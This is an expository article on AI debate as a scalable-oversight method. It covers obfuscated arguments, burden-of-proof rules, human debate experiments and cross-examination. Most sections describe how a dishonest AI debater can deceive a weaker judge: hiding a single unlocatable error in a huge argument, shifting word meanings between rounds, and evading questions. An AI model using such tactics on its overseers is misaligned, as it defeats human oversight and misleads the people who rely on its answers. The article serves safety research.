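# Burden of proof in AI debate protocols and the problem of obfuscated arguments

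## How AI debate works and how obfuscated arguments defeat it

Debate is a method for training AI systems. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, a weaker judge (usually a human) decides which argued better, and the verdict determines both systems' rewards. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions that people cannot judge unaided, such as whether a large piece of software is correct. A person may still be able to follow a debate about such a question, because each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

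This only works if the debaters can find the mistakes. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described false arguments whose error neither debater can locate, although both know the conclusion is wrong. They called these obfuscated arguments. Such arguments raise the question of the burden of proof, which courts have long had to settle: which side must prove something, and which side loses if neither proves anything?

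### The game and its purpose

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the second statement would choose Bali, and one who stopped after the third would choose Alaska, so the exchange has to continue until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows only one line of objection and reply through an enormous tree of possible ones, but if both players are strong, the result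 of that line is evidence about the whole tree.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

A single debate transcript proves little, because a win is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. Beth Barnes, who tested debate with human players at OpenAI, made this point in an interview with Daniel Filan. Debate instead relies on training the model over many rounds. Two copies of the model debate each other repeatedly, and if honesty wins more often than lying, the model learns to answer honestly. People need not judge every round, since another model can learn to imitate their verdicts. After training, a user can ask a question and just take the opening answer.

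Most later versions give the two players different jobs. The claimant puts forward an answer and defends it, and the objector disputes it. (The technical papers call the claimant Alice, the prover or the proposer, and the objector Bob, the estimator or the critic.)

### Splitting a claim until a person can judge it

Many claims are too large for a judge to evaluate, even with two debaters explaining them. The debaters therefore split such a claim into subclaims, pick one, split that, and continue until they reach a subclaim simple enough for the judge to check.

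Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers as an example. Suppose the claimant says that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The rules require it to say how many of them lie below 50. It answers 15, which is true, and so commits itself to 11 between 50 and 100. The objector knows that there are only 10 and picks that half. The claimant then puts 6 of its 11 primes below 75 and 5 above. The objector picks the upper part, which contains only 4. After at most seven halvings, they reach a single number, perhaps 91, which the claimant must call prime. To rule against the claimant, the judge only has to do some addition and divide 91 by 7, which gives 13.

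Such a split is called a decomposition. It needs an agreed rule, called the aggregator, for computing the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. For the primes, the rule is addition; for a proof, it is usually that all subclaims must be true. Repeated decomposition forms a tree. With *q* subclaims at each step and *d* levels of splitting, the tree ends in *q*<sup>*d*</sup> simple claims. Two subclaims and twenty levels give 1,048,576 simple claims, and the debate reaches only one of them. Mathematical treatments replace the judge with a human-judgment oracle, a source that answers simple questions and that an algorithm can query but not inspect.

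Practical debates would have the same structure but use ordinary language. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI system submits a large change to a program and a second system reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A human judge can look up the version number without having read the program.

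A good set of debate rules should guarantee both completeness, meaning that an honest claimant with a true answer can win, and soundness, meaning that an honest objector can defeat a false answer. Either is trivial to get alone, since a judge who always accepts the claimant's answer gives perfect completeness and one who always rejects it gives perfect soundness. The difficulty is getting both for bounded debaters, meaning those with limited computing power, which includes all real AI systems. A guarantee that an honest objector could win only with an impractical amount of computation would be useless for training, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that the honest objector win with effort comparable to the dishonest claimant's.

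The prime-counting game already has a hidden difficulty of this kind. At every halving, the objector had to know the true number of primes in each half. That is easy below 100, but nobody knows a fast way to do it for very large ranges. The original theory avoided this problem by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

### Burden of proof in law and argument

Courts regularly have to decide cases without being able to establish the truth. *Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988) defines the burden as an allocation, made within a dialogue, of how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other. The usual starting point is the maxim "He who asserts must prove." In Walton's example, a customer says that a dry cleaner lost her dress, but she has no receipt and the cleaner's books show no record of it. Nobody has established that she never handed the dress over, but she had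 to prove that she did and could not, so the judge makes a default ruling for the cleaner.

Lawyers divide the burden further. In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor separate the burden of production, a duty to offer some evidence on a point, from the burden of persuasion, a duty to convince the court of it in the end. In their later lecture slides, *Burdens of proof and presumptions* (2018), they identify who bears each burden by who would lose. The side with the burden of production loses on a point if nobody offers evidence for it, and the side with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is balanced. They also add a tactical burden, which no rule assigns. It falls on whichever side would probably lose if the proceedings stopped now, and it can shift between the sides many times.

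In a civil dispute over a contract, the plaintiff carries both legal burdens for the offer and its acceptance. If the defendant replies that she was insane when she accepted, she carries both burdens for her insanity, so the plaintiff wins if the evidence on it is evenly balanced. In a murder trial where the accused claims self-defence, the two burdens fall on different sides. The accused must produce some evidence of self-defence before the court will consider it, but the prosecution must then persuade the court that there was none.

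The murder trial is the closer model for debate. An objector might have to raise a specific doubt, which the claimant must then remove. How specific the doubt must be matters a great deal. A judge can examine the objection "this step is false", whereas "there is a mistake somewhere in these thousand steps" takes almost no effort to say and may still be true.

An objector's failure to find an error is evidence that an argument is sound only to the extent that the search was thorough. Walton gives the example of a man suspected of being a spy: if a thorough investigation finds no sign that he is one, it is reasonable to conclude, tentatively, that he is not. Nobody can search an obfuscated argument thoroughly, so failing to find an error in one is weak evidence that it has none.

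### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano define an obfuscated argument as one whose conclusion both debaters know is false, though neither knows which steps are flawed. A few flawed steps make the argument invalid, but it is too large for anyone to find them by working through it. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 decimal digits that is the product of two large secret primes. Multiplying two such primes is easy, but conventional computers have no known practical way of recovering them from the product, as Business Standard's *Explained* sets out, and part of internet security depends on that. Rumours in late 2026 had it that an AI laboratory had managed it. On 5 December 路老闆 (2026), in *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎*, found that no government, company or research team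 had announced any such thing. (Should the number fall, a larger one would serve the example equally well, unless someone found a fast method for factoring in general.)

Showing that the number is composite, meaning not prime, is much easier than finding its factors. For any prime *x* above 2, raising 2 to the power *x* − 1 and dividing by *x* leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so we know that 91 is composite without having found its factors, 7 and 13. Practical primality tests refine this idea and easily handle 617-digit numbers. Both debaters can run one, so both know that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors.

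A dishonest claimant now argues that it has none:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. It has no prime factor above *X*, other than possibly itself.

The claimant chooses *X* so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two statements are equally likely to be true. The objector can use the primality test to prove that at least one of them is false. But the rules require the objector to choose the false one, and an objector who could do that reliably could factor RSA-2048.

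A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 2<sup>1024</sup>. Suppose the claimant repeatedly halves that range, asserting each time that neither half contains a factor, and the objector picks a half to challenge. After 1,024 halvings, a single candidate remains, and the judge can check it with one division, so the debate is short enough to hold. But an objector who guesses each time has only a 2<sup>−1024</sup> chance of reaching the smaller prime, about one in 10<sup>308</sup>. Choosing correctly every time would amount to finding the factor, since each choice gives one of its binary digits.

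The roles can also be reversed, so that the claimant is honest and the objector is dishonest. The claimant says that RSA-2048 is composite and defends the primality test in two steps. The first is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test never errs when it reports a composite number. Both steps are correct, but the objector can still claim, exactly as the honest objector did, that one of the steps is wrong without being able to say which.

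Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would succeed. The two arguments look different, and the honest side could explain that checking a proof about primality is far easier than factoring. Failure to find a mistake in the proof would then count as evidence, but failure to find a factor would not. They are more concerned about obfuscated arguments that are harder to recognize. Mathematicians have believed some wrong proofs for years, and in experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano believed they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying.

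They also give a recipe for defending an answer. The debater chooses a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should be something an honest debater might say, and substantial enough to support the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends both of those statements in the same way.

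Formal logic shows the recipe at its barest. Let *F* be a false claim and *A* an unrelated statement that is as likely true as false. The claimant asserts *A*, and also "*A* implies *F*". In logic an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so exactly one of the two assertions is false, and which one depends on *A*. The claimant then defends the first with a new uncertain statement *B*, and the second with another, *C*. Four steps result, of which one is always false:

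| If *A* is | and | the only false step is |
|---|---|---|
| false | *B* is true | *B* implies *A* |
| false | *B* is false | (*B* implies *A*) implies *A* |
| true | *C* is true | *C* implies (*A* implies *F*) |
| true | *C* is false | (*C* implies (*A* implies *F*)) implies (*A* implies *F*) |

Someone who knows none of *A*, *B* and *C* must give each step a one-in-four chance of being the false one. Each further round doubles the number of steps, but still only one is false. After ten rounds in total there are 1,024 steps, so any given step is almost certainly true even though the conclusion is false.

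### The dilemma of the default ruling

The judge may therefore face a long argument for a true answer, with a dishonest objector insisting that it hides an error, or a long argument for a false answer, with an honest objector insisting the same. In both cases, the claimant says that an error is unlikely. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the first case and almost always correct in the second.

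Spot checks barely help when a single wrong step can invalidate a long argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random will miss the error 99% of the time. If the judge initially thought the argument equally likely to be sound or to contain one error, finding ten correct steps should raise their confidence that it is sound from 50% to only about 50.25%. To have a 95% chance of catching the error, the judge would have to check 950 steps, and a judge who could do that would have little need for a debate. Spot checks work better if the argument can survive a few mistakes. If a false conclusion would need 100 wrong steps out of the 1,000, ten checks will find at least one about 65% of the time. This is why Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or robust enough that it would take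 many flaws to make it fail.

A judge also cannot identify an obfuscated argument by its form. Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every part being right, but the same is true of many honest arguments. They also differ from the debater's actual reasons for its view, but an honest expert's argument often does too. She may know the answer from long experience and have to construct a laborious chain of steps for a judge who lacks that experience. The honest claimant could get around this problem by convincing the judge that any error would have been found. But sometimes that is untrue, or is true for reasons the claimant cannot convey.

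The rules must therefore specify who wins when neither debater can prove their point. If the claimant wins by default, a false answer wins whenever the claimant can obfuscate the argument for it, so the protocol is no longer sound and training rewards obfuscation. If the objector wins by default, a vague suspicion is enough to defeat any long argument that needs all its steps. The protocol is then no longer complete, and the claimant learns to avoid true answers that it cannot defend briefly.

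Legal practice offers some guidance, though it is limited. One consideration is how much harm each error does. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people go free because they regard convicting the innocent as worse. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, describes an airline pilot who has no evidence of further turbulence but still tells the passengers to fasten their seat belts, since wearing one needlessly is a minor inconvenience and an injury could be serious. By that reasoning, a cautious designer would let the objector win. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough to check, and with a cautious default, nothing could be learned from debate about those decisions. Debate also differs from the dry cleaner's case. A customer can ordinarily keep a receipt, so it is fair to hold its absence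 against her. In the RSA debate, the honest objector lacks the decisive evidence because no one knows how to obtain it, so penalizing the objector will not produce it.

What the designers of later protocols could change was the work each side has to do before the default applies. They have tried recursive debate, cross-examination, doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and, in 2026, a successor to the last of these. Three questions bring out the differences:

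- **Who writes the argument down?** The claimant may have to supply all of it in advance, or only the parts that the debate reaches.
- **Who must locate the error?** The objector may have to name a false step, or may need only to express doubt in a form that the claimant must then answer.
- **Who loses if nobody can locate it?** Between bounded debaters an obfuscated argument ends in exactly this position, so the answer decides whether obfuscation pays.

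## Recursive debate: the objector must find the faulty step

The prime-counting game is a small case of recursive debate, the protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In general form, the rules are these:

1. The claimant answers the main question.
2. The claimant splits the question into *q* subclaims and says of each whether it is true. The aggregator, applied to these answers, must yield the main answer.
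3. The objector picks one subclaim that it thinks the claimant has answered wrongly.
4. That subclaim becomes the new question, which the claimant must split in turn.
5. After *d* rounds, the remaining subclaim is simple enough for the judge to check. If the claimant's answer to it is correct, the claimant wins the whole debate. Otherwise the objector wins.

One small subclaim can decide the whole debate because correct answers to the subclaims always yield the correct main answer. If the main answer is wrong, at least one answer below it must also be wrong, so an objector who picks a wrong answer in every round will end at one that the judge can recognize as wrong. If the claimant has answered everything correctly, the objector can never reach such an endpoint. The protocol is therefore complete and sound, provided that the objector can tell at every level which answer is wrong.

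The claimant writes down only the parts of the argument that the debate reaches. In a debate of twenty rounds with two subclaims per round, it writes 40 subclaims from a tree with over a million endpoints. The objector loses if it cannot find the error.

A dishonest objector might try to avoid losing by disputing one step after another. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a proof of several thousand pages in which the objector names one lemma as the first mistake. By calling it the first, the objector accepts every earlier step and has to win or lose the debate on that lemma.

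### The 2018 result

Irving and colleagues asked how hard a question a weak judge could settle by watching perfect players debate. Their judge is any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without the players, the judge can settle only questions it can answer itself (the class P). If the claimant may make one statement, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check but perhaps hard to find, as with a sudoku (the class NP). If the objector may reply, the judge can settle whether the claimant has a statement that no reply defeats. Each further statement adds another level to the questions the judge can settle. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial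 amount of memory, however long it takes.

The proof uses a textbook theorem that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a statement of the form "there is an *x*<sub>0</sub> such that for every *x*<sub>1</sub> there is an *x*<sub>2</sub> such that …", ending in a condition that the judge can check. The claimant chooses a value at each "there is", and the objector chooses one at each "for every". The side that is right about the statement always has a choice that keeps it right, whatever the other side chooses, so it wins with perfect play. Go with a limit on the number of turns already has this form, and two debaters can settle whether the first player wins by playing the game while the judge checks the rules and counts the score.

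In recursive debate, the objector can locate an error in a long computation by repeatedly halving it. Suppose the claimant states the result of a computation with 2<sup>100</sup> steps. It must also state the contents of the computer's memory halfway through. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and the objector picks a half that contains one. Repeating this for 100 rounds leaves a single step for the judge to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this halving as their standard decomposition. Each round produces two subclaims, both of which must be correct, and the depth equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps.

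Halving fails when the steps involve chance. A dishonest claimant can then choose random outcomes that are each plausible but would almost never occur together. The objector may see that the final result is absurd, but no individual step is wrong. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

Perfect play also takes a lot of computation. In the prime-counting game, a range up to 2<sup>200</sup> takes only 200 halvings, but the objector needs true counts to choose between the halves. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes about the square root of the size of the range, here 2<sup>100</sup> steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years. The theorem doesn't account for this computation because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

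That assumption was already common in complexity theory. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of unlimited provers persuading a polynomial-time verifier to work by Chandra and others in 1981. Irving and colleagues called their result an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano later described the hope that AI systems would have compact representations of problems whose human-readable solutions are enormous, and that a debate could spell out only the disputed part.

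### Human debaters and physics problems

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested the protocol with people in place of the AI systems. As Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, two debaters who understood a problem well argued before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a worse one by any means available. Most of the problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Such questions need little mathematics but confuse most people. The team rejected a question about slinkies because videos showed what happened and none of the debaters could explain why.

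In the first debates, debaters freely exchanged statements of up to 350 characters, and online workers judged them. The team then brought in better judges who could question the debaters, but even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. It set this high target because a small statistical advantage for honesty would not show that lying was a losing strategy.

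Evasion was an early problem. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice had varying density. The dishonest debater claimed not to understand what "varying" meant and asked a different question. The team responded by structuring the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters simultaneously gave an argument of two to four claims, within 250 characters, and then listed objections to the other's argument. Each debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and the winner of the last round won the debate. The judge was told to assume that exactly one debater was honest, and so to accept any claim both debaters agreed on and rule against a debater shown to have lied even once.

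Structure exposed further problems, and Barnes and Christiano list the rules that the team added in response.

Sometimes every claim in a dishonest argument was true but the argument as a whole was misleading, so the honest debater had no false claim to pick. The team therefore gave each round an extra question that the debaters could choose to pursue: given all the answers in this round, which main answer is better? The team also had judges compare two answers to a question instead of deciding whether a claim was true, since it can be hard to say whether a sentence like "the King of France is bald" is true. To counter debaters who changed the meaning of their words between rounds, the team introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent.

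The protocol also needed a rule for choosing where to continue. When the team let a randomly selected debater choose, a dishonest one could return to the same question whenever its turn came, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could decide. To prevent this, the team had both debaters say after each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. If only one is willing, that debater chooses, and if both are, one is selected at random. If neither is willing, the debate ends. Barnes explained to Filan (2021) that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and earn them all back by exposing it, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps giving up points without finding a mistake.

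When debaters gave probabilities, the team switched to a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best expected score by stating its real probability. Awarding the win to whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome would reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater would win 98% of the time. The team instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. Relative to the honest debater, the dishonest one then gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so on average it falls behind by about 0.09 points per claim.

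The last of these rules dealt with claims that depend on each other. An honest debater may know that *A* and *B* cannot both be true without knowing which is false. If it gives each a 50% chance separately, it appears to allow a 25% chance that both are true. The rule made debaters answer each question assuming that the earlier answers in the same argument were right. The honest debater could then give *A* 50%, and *B* 0% if *A* is true. This let the debater express exactly what it knew about a suspicious argument, but did not help it find the error.

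The team wanted judges who could reason but did not already know the physics, so it accepted only candidates who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. A separate person, who did not see the debate, settled disputes about what the original question meant.

### How obfuscation appeared in the experiments

The problem appeared in an early debate about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, was confident that, ignoring friction, the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer from Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, and each step of that argument seemed reasonable. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not say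 where. Barnes and colleagues explain that, under the rules of the time, an argument counted as correct if the other side could not point out a flaw in it.

Barnes and colleagues resisted letting the judge decide that the perpetual-motion argument is the better of the two. The judge would then be weighing two large arguments in a field they do not understand, which recursive debate is meant to avoid.

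In August 2020, Barnes invited people skilled in argument and deception to try to beat trained honest debaters (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*). Judges would have five minutes and would rule only on the final round. The team expected honest debaters to win if they understood their answer and had practised. By December, Barnes and Christiano were reporting the problem of obfuscated arguments.

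They also wrote out honest arguments for comparison, which looked uncomfortably similar. Each node in a tree is one question with its competing answers, and two of the trees had around 30 nodes each when less than half complete. An honest argument about three icebergs had more than 20 nodes with only one branch finished, and they thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge ruled on one particular node as it stood.

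The debaters barely disagreed about the simplest questions, at the ends of the branches, where the largest gap was roughly 100% against 96%. A gap that small is enough for a dishonest objector. If an argument needs 60 independent steps and the objector concedes each with 98% probability, the chance that all of them hold is only about 30%. The judge then has to tell near-certainty from something slightly less. Suppose the honest debater gives a step 99.9% and the dishonest one gives it 96%. Under logarithmic scoring, the honest debater scores better only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure of the step. If the honest debater says 99.99%, the judge must be 99.3% sure. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

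The team constructed obfuscated arguments and looked for the flaws themselves, but did not run a controlled test. Barnes told Filan that they had not robustly shown that the strategy works, and that others should not necessarily be convinced. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, she said nobody had tested this systematically. The experiments give good reason to worry about obfuscation in ordinary language, but they do not measure how often it would succeed.

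### The odds of finding the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the problem with an idealized case. The claimant splits a false claim into *q* subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which. The objector picks the false one with probability 1/*q*. If it does, the claimant splits that subclaim in the same way, so the probability of picking correctly in all of *d* rounds is 1/*q*<sup>*d*</sup>. The objector loses if it picks wrong even once, because the subclaims below a true subclaim can all be true.

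Barnes and Christiano's formal-logic recipe produces this case with *q* = 2. It begins by defending a false claim *F* with an unrelated statement *A* and "*A* implies *F*". The number of false steps stays at one because of how the claimant defends each later claim *X*. The claimant picks a new statement *B* that is as likely true as false, and defends *X* with two subclaims, "*B* implies *X*" and "(*B* implies *X*) implies *X*". An implication is false only if its premise is true and its conclusion is false.

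- If *X* is true, both subclaims are true, since each is an implication that ends in *X*.
- If *X* is false and *B* is true, "*B* implies *X*" is false. The other subclaim then starts from something false, so it is true.
- If *X* is false and *B* is false, "*B* implies *X*" is true. The other subclaim then leads from something true to something false, so it is false.

Every false claim therefore has exactly one false subclaim, and a true claim has none. Since the argument starts from one false claim, it has exactly one false step at every depth. Which side the error is on depends only on whether *B* is true, so an objector who does not know this has an even chance of picking correctly. The chance of picking correctly in all *d* rounds is 1/2<sup>*d*</sup>.

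The claimant must use the recipe's more elaborate implications to keep false steps from accumulating. If it defended every claim *X* with a new *B* and "*B* implies *X*", as it did in the first round, half of its true claims would rest on a false *B*. False steps would accumulate until they made up about a third of the argument, and a judge could find one with a few spot checks.

The team's rules allowed two to four claims per argument. Even in a debate of that size, an objector who guesses has a poor chance of reaching the error. The last column of the table gives the number of independent debates needed for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once.

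| Subclaims per round (*q*) | Rounds (*d*) | Final steps (*q*<sup>*d*</sup>) | Chance of finding the error | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 81 | 1.2% | about 240 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,024 | 0.1% | about 3,070 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | about 3.1 million |

When an argument has 1,024 final steps, repeating the debate to find the faulty one would take three times as long as having the judge read them all. Training would also barely discourage the lie, because a claimant using the faulty argument would win 1,023 of 1,024 debates, while an honest claimant would win all 1,024.

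More errors help the objector, but each random choice discards about half of them. In the two-way splits that Barnes and colleagues consider, the objector will probably find nothing if the number of rounds is well above the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors. With 1,000 errors, ten random choices leave about one error in the part still under debate. After twenty, the chance that any remain is about one in a thousand.

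One example resembles counting primes. Both debaters can count exactly within small blocks but can only estimate larger ranges, except for one large range whose correct total they know. The claimant overstates that total by 8. At each halving, the claimant estimates the count in both halves and divides the discrepancy equally between them. If the range contains 1,024 blocks and the estimates are good, only about 8 blocks end up with a wrong count. An objector who picks halves at random reaches one of these blocks less than 1% of the time, even though both debaters knew from the start that the total was wrong.

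Deducting points each time the objector chooses the next subject makes matters worse for an honest objector who cannot locate the error. Suppose exposing an error earns one point and each choice loses a thousandth of a point. Over ten rounds of two-way splits, the objector gives up 0.01 points for a 1-in-1,024 chance of earning one point. It loses points on average, so it is sensible to stop choosing and let the debate end. The deduction was supposed to penalize a debater who could not find a mistake because there was none, but it equally penalizes one who cannot find a mistake that exists.

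Obfuscation also removes the reduction in work that recursion offered. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers an AI system that solves a problem in steps that people cannot judge, but that can each be expanded into many simpler steps that people can judge. Suppose there are 1,000 original steps and each expands into 1,000 simpler ones. The full argument has a million steps, but in a two-level debate the claimant writes out only 2,000, which are the original 1,000 and the 1,000 that make up the step the objector disputes. If one of the original steps is wrong and neither side knows which, the objector can be sure of finding it only by expanding them all, which brings the total back to a million.

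### What bounded debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that it could verify itself. In complexity theory terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only what lies in the class MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin supplies a written proof of limited length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices. If the claim is true, there must be a proof that Arthur accepts with probability above two thirds, and if it is false, the probability that he accepts must be below one third for every attempted proof. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Arthur may also ask for human judgments.

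If the objector in a debate can be sure of finding an error only by working through the whole argument, the argument has to be short enough to work through, so the claimant could have written it out in full. Barnes and Christiano point out that both debaters could then submit their complete arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than MA, and debate was supposed to make usable the enormous arguments that lie in the gap between them.

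A reader of their report proposed nearly the same thing, with each debater writing a detailed argument at the start that the other may quote. Barnes agreed that this works and thought it was close to how people would run debates in practice. But the work required grows with the length of the argument, so the method can only solve problems in the complexity class MA.

The restriction matters outside complexity theory too. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably 90% confident in far more claims than they could support, in reasonable time, with an explicit argument whose every step a layperson could verify. AI systems may have the same difficulty. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In a recursive debate, the model would say how well the rule worked on each half of the training data and invite the objector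 to dispute either figure. Neither debater will remember these figures, because an efficient learner keeps the rule and discards the records. The model therefore cannot defend the rule under questioning, even if the rule is excellent.

The MA limit describes what could be trusted under the debate rules at the time. To go further, researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without debating each case.

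Another reader suggested a more direct reply to obfuscation. An honest debater who recognizes the trick could open a debate about whether this is the kind of argument in which nobody could find an error. That might well succeed in the RSA-2048 example, and Barnes called it the obvious next step, but she worried that the honest debater may be unable to justify its suspicion. After solving many problems, a physicist might feel that one approach to a question will turn out messy and another clean, but that feeling comes from experience and has no chain of steps for a judge to follow. An argument that looks wrong to every expert can still win if none of them can explain why to the judge. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

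## Cross-examination: the claimant must answer consistently

An objector can pick out the false subclaim only if each subclaim keeps one meaning. In the physics debates, the meanings often shifted. One debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If the objector disputed that the iceberg displaces more water, the debater took "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, which does displace more. If the objector disputed the overflow, the debater took it to mean the ice and its air together, and the tub really would overflow if they displaced more water.

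In the general trick that Barnes and colleagues describe, the claimant supports *Y* with two subclaims, "*X*" and "*X* implies *Y*", where *X* is ambiguous. On one reading *X* is true but does not imply *Y*, and on another it implies *Y* but is false. Once the objector attacks a subclaim, the claimant chooses the reading that makes it true. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this path-dependent lying, because the claimant can assert something on one path through the tree of arguments and deny it on another.

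The judge can't rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because with 250 characters per argument honest debaters are ambiguous too. For example, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the volume of ice under the water or to the water displaced by the iceberg's whole weight. Splitting an argument makes this worse, since each piece loses the context that made its meaning clear. An objector can ask which of two readings the claimant intends, but some concepts take more text to define than the judge has time to read.

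### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes first considered making debaters list in advance every claim they might need. She gave up on this because the list would be impossibly long, especially with an opponent looking for questions it did not cover. A conversation with Chelsea Voss led to a better idea, which was to question an earlier version of the debater. The rules are:

1. When a debater writes a claim, an objection or an answer, the system saves a copy of the debater as it is at that moment.
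2. Later, the opponent may ask this copy a question of up to 200 characters. The copy does not know what has happened since, including which subclaim the debate went into.
3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters.
4. The opponent may ask about ten times and choose which exchange to show the judge. The exchange takes the place of an argument in that round.

As Barnes explained to Filan, a statement then means whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it. Language models are easy to copy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one can run the same model several times, or just remove the debate's earlier messages from its context before asking.

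A small example from Barnes and colleagues shows how cross-examination can catch a claimant. The claimant says there are 5 primes up to 10, when there are only 4 (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that there are 3 primes between 0 and 5 and 2 between 5 and 10. When challenged, it lists 2, 3 and 5 for the lower range and 5 and 7 for the upper range. Each list looks fine on its own, but the claimant has counted 5 twice.

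Before choosing a range, the objector asks the saved copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the answer is no, the upper range contains only 7, and the objector challenges the upper subclaim. If the answer is yes, the objector asks whether the lower range also includes 5. If it doesn't, that range contains only 2 and 3, so the lower subclaim is false. If it does, the ranges overlap, and the objector disputes the step of adding the two counts.

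If the claimant answers at random, with each answer equally likely, asking the saved copy the same question ten times will produce both answers 99.8% of the time, and the objector can show the judge the contradiction. If the claimant usually gives one answer, the objector can plan around it, because both debaters are copies of one model and each should know how the other would answer. If the claimant later switches, asking the saved copy ten times will almost certainly produce the usual answer at least once.

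A claimant might also refuse to give a definite answer. The objector can then rephrase the question, or show the refusal to the judge if the claimant later relies on the point it would not confirm. Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about this but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule. Their practical evidence was a few examples in which cross-examination seemed promising.

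*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" in another sense, for a procedure in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single wrong step. Nobody questions a copy.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination lets the judge settle harder questions. Recursive debate checks a long computation by halving it, which works only if the judge can read the contents of the computer's memory at each midpoint. If the memory is larger than the whole debate transcript, the claimant can only describe it, and an enormous number of memory states may fit the description. The claimant can then use one state to defend the first half of the computation and another to defend the second.

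Cross-examination lets the objector ask a copy of the claimant, saved at the start, for any single bit of the memory at any step. If the copy answers consistently, its answers define a complete history of the computation, although nobody has written it down. When the claimed result is false, that history contains a wrong step. The objector steers the debate to that step, and the judge checks it by comparing a few bits. If the claimant changes a bit at the last moment to make the step look right, the objector quotes the copy's earlier answer.

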